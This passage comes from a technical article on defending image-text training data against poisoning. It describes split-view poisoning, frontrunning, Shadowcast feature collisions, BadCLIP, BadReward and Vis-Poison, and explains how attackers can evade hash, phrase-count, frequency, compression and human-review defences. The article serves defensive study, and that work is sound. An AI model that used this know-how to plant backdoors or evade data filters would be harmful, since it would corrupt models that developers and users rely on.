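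| Pixel statistics | Whether the colour values are unusual for a photo | No | Possibly | Only if the image is altered |
| Human review | What a person notices | Yes | No | Only if the reviewer looks for it |

### Images that change after cataloguing

The maintainers of large web image collections often publish a list of captions and web addresses instead of the images. Developers download the images later, sometimes years after the maintainers catalogued them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes how an attacker can exploit this delay by buying an expired web domain and putting a new image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the developer receive different images from the same address. They calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either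 LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of these collections. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

The attacker controls the image but not the caption, which is already on the list, and can still create more than one kind of poison. If the caption describes a low-fuel light, the attacker can supply a photo of a check-engine light, which is mislabelling, or a photo of a low-fuel light with the features of a check-engine light, which is a feature collision.

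A cryptographic hash detects both. A common one, SHA-256, converts a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same output. The maintainers publish the hash of each image along with its address, and the developer discards any downloaded file whose hash doesn't match. The result doesn't depend on what the new image shows or on how any encoder represents it.

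Strict hash matching also discards clean data, because a mismatch shows that a file changed but not that anyone poisoned it. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, so a photo no longer matches after a website resizes, crops or recompresses it. *LENS-GRF* (2026), which checked a collection of acne photos for duplicates, notes that files with different hashes may still be crops of the same picture.

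A perceptual hash summarises the broad visual pattern of a picture, so near-identical pictures get the same or similar hashes. *HarmTrace* (2026), which describes a collection of 10,662 memes, used exact pixel hashes to confirm that no image appeared in both the training and test sets. It then used perceptual hashes to find near-duplicates, which people reviewed.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to an image, which is a disadvantage for finding feature collisions. A Shadowcast image differs from its source photo by at most 8 steps in any colour value, so a perceptual hash would probably match the two. A developer who used perceptual hashes to keep harmlessly resized photos could keep the collisions as well.

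Hashes don't help if the poison was already present when the maintainers catalogued the collection. If a contributor submits an altered photo of Biden, the published hash is the hash of the altered photo, and every later download matches it. The same problem arises with frontrunning, the other attack Carlini and colleagues describe, in which the attacker edits a source such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. Volunteers may soon undo the edit, but it remains in the snapshot, and any hash made from the snapshot will match the edited version. A better defence would be to include an edit only after it has survived for some time.

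### Records of who supplied the data

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published *AI Data Security*, which gives guidance on securing training data. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the guidance covers split-view poisoning and frontrunning, and repeats the $60 figure.

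The NSA guidance recommends hashes and several kinds of source record, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). One kind is a signed, append-only ledger, which logs changes to the data and which nobody can secretly rewrite. Another is content credentials, which are signed details of an image's origin and editing history. The guidance also recommends that data providers certify what they supply.

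These records can establish where a pair came from, but a dishonest contributor can still sign a poisoned photo. They are more useful after a reviewer or another check finds a poisoned pair, because the developer can then remove everything else from the same account. Limiting the number of pairs per contributor also makes an attack slightly harder. Shadowcast needed about 30 pairs to succeed more than 60% of the time, so with a limit of five pairs each, the attacker would need about six accounts.

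### Counting repeated phrases

An attacker who wants a model to produce a certain phrase may repeat it in many poisoned texts. One of TraceGuard's six measures checks for this repetition by recording how common each text's most common short phrase is in the whole collection.

Li and colleagues tested this measure alone on five attacks, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs. The table compares its recall with that of the CLIP score in the same experiment.

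| Attack | How it works | Phrase count | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | An ordinary word serves as the trigger, along with slight changes to the image | 100% | 12% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | An ordinary subject in the image triggers a chosen phrase | 58% | 13% |
| BadCLIP | A visual pattern triggers a chosen meaning, with natural captions | 28% | 2% |
| Shadowcast | Altered images link one concept to another | 2% | 2% |
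| MP-Nav | Plausible pairs link one concept to another | 0% | 10% |

The result for Concept-Guided Backdoor is encouraging because this attack resembles the bicycle photos that promote a brand of tyre. An auditor that only compares text with image would pass those photos. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the question-answering auditor VDC caught 15% of this poison and removed 10% of the clean pairs. The phrase count does better because it tests for repetition rather than a mismatch between text and image.

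For BadCLIP, the advantage over the CLIP score is less certain. A CLIP-score filter caught 98% of BadCLIP's poison in the main comparison, so the 2% it caught in this experiment may not be typical.

On Shadowcast and MP-Nav, the phrase count did worse than random removal, which would have caught 5%. The poisoned texts contained fewer common phrases than the clean ones. For Shadowcast, the typical score was lower by 1.77 times the interquartile range of the clean scores, probably because a language model had rewritten each caption separately, while ordinary captions often reuse stock phrases. With 50 poisoned pairs among 3,500 clean ones, even a name used in every poisoned caption appears in only about 1.4% of the collection.

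The phrase count and the CLIP score share no components, yet both miss nearly all of the Shadowcast poison. A developer who runs both and finds nothing therefore gains almost no evidence that the data is free of Shadowcast poison.

An attacker can also avoid repetition by varying the wording. If 300 of 30,000 pairs are poisoned and all contain one phrase, that phrase appears in 1% of the collection. If the attacker divides them equally among eight wordings with no phrase in common, each wording appears in only 0.125%. Repetition was easy to detect in Text-Guided Backdoor because about 5% of its training data was poisoned, judging by how much TraceGuard removed in another test. But rewording made even this attack difficult for the complete TraceGuard filter to detect.

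A phrase count can help as part of a larger filter. When Li and colleagues removed TraceGuard's two phrase-based measures, its first selection of suspicious pairs caught 6.9% of the Text-Guided Backdoor poison instead of 25.6%. One of those measures also uses CLIP's encoders, so the gain did not come from counting alone.

### Clean data lost to the filter

TraceGuard gets high recall on most attacks by combining phrase counts with encoder features, but it also removes pairs from collections with no poison. Li and colleagues ran it on clean pairs from three sources, then on a mixture with equal numbers of pairs from those three and a fourth, CIRR. The table gives the share of clean pairs TraceGuard removed.

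| Source | Filtered alone | Filtered as part of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO training set | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO validation set | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | – | 25.8% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.0% |

TraceGuard removed eight times as large a share of CC3M's pairs when it screened the mixture as when it screened CC3M alone. It ranks each pair against the rest of the collection, so a pair that is ordinary in CC3M can be unusual next to pairs from COCO. Part of the difference may be due to the captions, which come from web pages in CC3M and were written by paid annotators in COCO.

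The losses also change the balance of the data. CC3M supplied 25% of the mixture before filtering and about 18% afterwards. If a source covers subjects that the others lack, the target model could become worse at those subjects even without an attack.

TraceGuard is not designed to conclude that a collection is clean. If no group of pairs stands out clearly, it starts with the most suspicious 1% of its ranking. Li and colleagues warn that removing a pair does not prove that a contributor acted maliciously. The developer shouldn't treat a removal as proof of an attack either.

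A hash check removes nothing from a clean collection if the files are unchanged. False positives occur when websites have edited their images, so a developer can reduce these errors by storing the original files instead of downloading the images again.

### Pixel statistics and frequency analysis

Making a feature collision leaves small changes across the image, which a developer can look for without an encoder. One method is frequency analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves represent broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves represent edges, texture and fine noise.

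Let X(f) be the strength of wave f in the original photo, and Δ(f) its strength in the attacker's alteration. The altered photo then has strength

X(f) + Δ(f)

Most photos have more energy at low spatial frequencies (gradual changes across the image) than at high ones (fine detail). A faint alteration is therefore hard to find at low frequencies but may stand out at high ones. A simple test flags photos with an unusually high share of their energy at high frequencies.

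Frequency analysis could catch altered images that an auditor sharing the target's encoder would pass, such as those in the strawberry attack on reward models. But it can't detect plain mislabelling or true but harmful captions, because the images in those cases are unaltered.

Ordinary photos also vary in how much high-frequency content they have, which could cause false positives. Sensor noise in dark photos, exaggerated edges in sharpened ones, and fine texture in photos of gravel all add to it.

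The alterations are also no larger than the damage from ordinary lossy compression, which commonly gives peak signal-to-noise ratios between 30 and 50 decibels. Duan and colleagues report ratios of 35.4 to 36.0 decibels for the altered images in their attack, BadReward, compared with the originals. This is a typical change of about 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A frequency test therefore has to detect the pattern of the alteration, not just its size, without access to the original.

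An attacker who knows about the test can also penalise high frequencies while making the image. Li and colleagues note that this can limit frequency traces, and that adaptive attacks have repeatedly concealed the differences detectors look for without losing their effect. Hiding a collision from a frequency test doesn't necessarily weaken the poison, as hiding it from an auditor with the target's encoder does, because the attacker can look for other pixel changes that produce the same features. The restriction might still weaken the attack, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested frequency analysis on Shadowcast images.

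### Forensic detectors that are neural networks

Some image forensics tools also use neural networks, so a developer can't assume they are free of learned blind spots. *OCBI* (2026), for example, describes a network trained on 4,865 entries in CASIA v2.0, a collection of edited photos, to mark the manipulated region of a picture. Such a network may not recognise a Shadowcast image, where the faint changes can cover the whole picture. A forensic network could also contain a CLIP encoder, and might then fail on the same images as the auditor.

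TruFor, a widely used forensic network, did badly in a recent test on another kind of attack. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change details that answer a particular question, such as the number of toes on a rooster. They then planted the images in a database that vision-language models search for evidence when answering questions. TruFor flags images that score above 0.5. It gave 180 edited images an average score of 0.11 and flagged only seven of them (3.89%).

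That attack does not poison training data, but somebody could use the same images to do so. Suppose a contributor edits a photo of a rooster to add an extra toe, and submits it with a caption that gives the wrong number of toes as a fact about roosters. Because the caption matches the edited photo, a person or an auditor would need to know how many toes roosters have to find the error.

Checking the claim in the caption might work better. Liang and colleagues had a model caption the edited images, then ran a filter for malicious instructions and a web-based fact-check on the captions. Together, the two checks blocked 22.78% of them. Many of the captions never mentioned the edited detail, so there was nothing false to find. The same checks often blocked older attacks that stated the false information in text. A pair meant to teach a false fact through its caption usually has to state that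 fact, so a fact-checker can check it. A fact-checker that only receives text doesn't depend on a vision encoder, although it may use a language model that makes its own errors.

### Compressing images before training

A developer can compress every image to try to destroy alterations instead of looking for them. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size.

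Suppose compression rounds each strength to the nearest multiple of 10. If an attacker changes a strength from 13 to 14, the change disappears because both values round to 10, but a change from 14 to 16 becomes larger because the values round to 10 and 20. An attacker who accounts for the rounding can favour changes that survive.

Xu and colleagues applied JPEG compression to all the training images before fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, and the Shadowcast attack remained effective on three of the four tasks. When they included an approximation of JPEG in the process of making the poisoned images, the attack's success rate rose in most cases. So compression can stop some collisions, but a developer can't rely on it, especially against an attacker who expects it.

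Compression changes every image, clean or poisoned, without identifying which are poisoned. It does not correct a false caption on an unaltered photo, and a visible trigger such as a white square would normally survive it.

To get a verdict, the developer has to compare results before and after compression. If J(x) is the compressed version of image x, one possible score is

‖F(x) − F(J(x))‖

where F is the target's encoder. For an ordinary photo of Biden, the features should change little. For a fragile collision, they should move away from Trump's and back towards Biden's, giving a high score. A collision made to survive compression would have a low score and pass. This test also depends on the encoder, so it is no longer a check without a neural network. It would add a different kind of evidence from the same encoder.

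The developer should verify hashes before compressing the images, because compression changes a file's hash. The auditor should then check the compressed images, because the target model will learn from those. If the auditor checks the originals instead, an attacker could design an image whose features are harmless before compression and harmful afterwards.

### What human reviewers catch

People don't use CLIP's features to recognise a politician or a warning light, so an alteration aimed at an encoder won't necessarily fool them. People are good at finding mislabelled images, including photos altered to fool the encoder and given false captions. Xu and colleagues designed Shadowcast with correct captions because people can spot mismatched pairs more easily.

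Reviewers can usually check only a sample. Suppose a collection has 3,500 clean pairs and 30 mislabelled ones. A reviewer who recognises every wrong caption has a 58% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 pairs, and a 93% chance in a sample of 300. If only 0.01% of a web collection is mislabelled, the reviewer needs a sample of about 30,000 pairs for a 95% chance.

Checking more pairs doesn't help against clean-label poison, which looks right to a person. Duan and colleagues tested this on BadReward, the attack that includes the strawberry example. They prepared 120 pairs of pictures, 20 for each of six attack goals. Each pair had an attractive but altered picture and a worse one. Three human annotators independently judged each pair without being told which pictures were altered.

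The annotators' combined choice was the altered picture in 110 of the 120 pairs (91.67%). Individual annotators chose it in 78.33% to 89.17% of pairs. In a separate task, they looked for anything anomalous, and their combined judgement flagged only one of the 120 altered pictures. Duan and colleagues describe the study as small, but the result is what one would expect from the design of the attack.

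Repeating the annotation confirms the poisoned label instead of correcting it. Crowdsourcing platforms also test annotators with questions that have known answers and give them trust scores. These measures can identify careless annotators, but they don't address this attack, which depends on annotators labeling carefully.

### Why a good average score can find little poison

Duan and colleagues also tried a statistical test on the poisoned pictures, and at first sight its result seems to conflict with the human study. The test measured how far a picture's features lay from those of typical clean pictures, using the Mahalanobis distance:

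d = √((g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ))

Here g is the picture's feature vector, μ is the average vector for clean pictures, and Σ describes how clean features vary together. The test had an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.808, so a randomly chosen poisoned picture scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 81% of the time.

The annotators and the distance test could reach different results because the annotators judged the visible pictures, while the test used features from the encoder that the attacker had targeted. The test therefore depends on that encoder, although it needs no further neural network once it has the features.

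The AUROC is also a misleading measure of how much poison the test could remove, because it averages performance over all thresholds, including those that would discard much of the clean data. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean pictures, the test caught only 6.4% of the poisoned ones, and with it set to flag 5%, the test caught 23.8%.

If clean and poisoned scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.808 would correspond to recall of about 14% and 34% at those two rates. Actual recall was lower, so the poisoned images tended to be moderately unusual but were seldom among the most unusual. With 45,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, the 1% setting would remove about 450 clean pairs and 58 poisoned ones.

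Even the AUROC may be too favourable. The image generator Flux.1 made the poisoned pictures in this test, while the clean ones came from 18 generators. Duan and colleagues warn that the test may partly have detected the difference between generators. Isolation Forest, another outlier-detection method, had an AUROC of 0.417 on the same features, which is worse than chance.

### Letting a person check the encoder's description

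Human review could detect more feature collisions if reviewers judged the encoder's output as well as the caption. A developer could ask an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 to describe each picture, then ask a person whether the description is right. The person would replace the auditor with an unaffected encoder in a disagreement test, and an attacker has no copy of that person's visual system to optimise against. The method would produce false positives when the model made ordinary mistakes, and it might miss collisions too weak to change the description. Duan and colleagues' annotators judged only the pictures and prompts, so their results don't measure how well people would detect collisions if they also saw the model's description.
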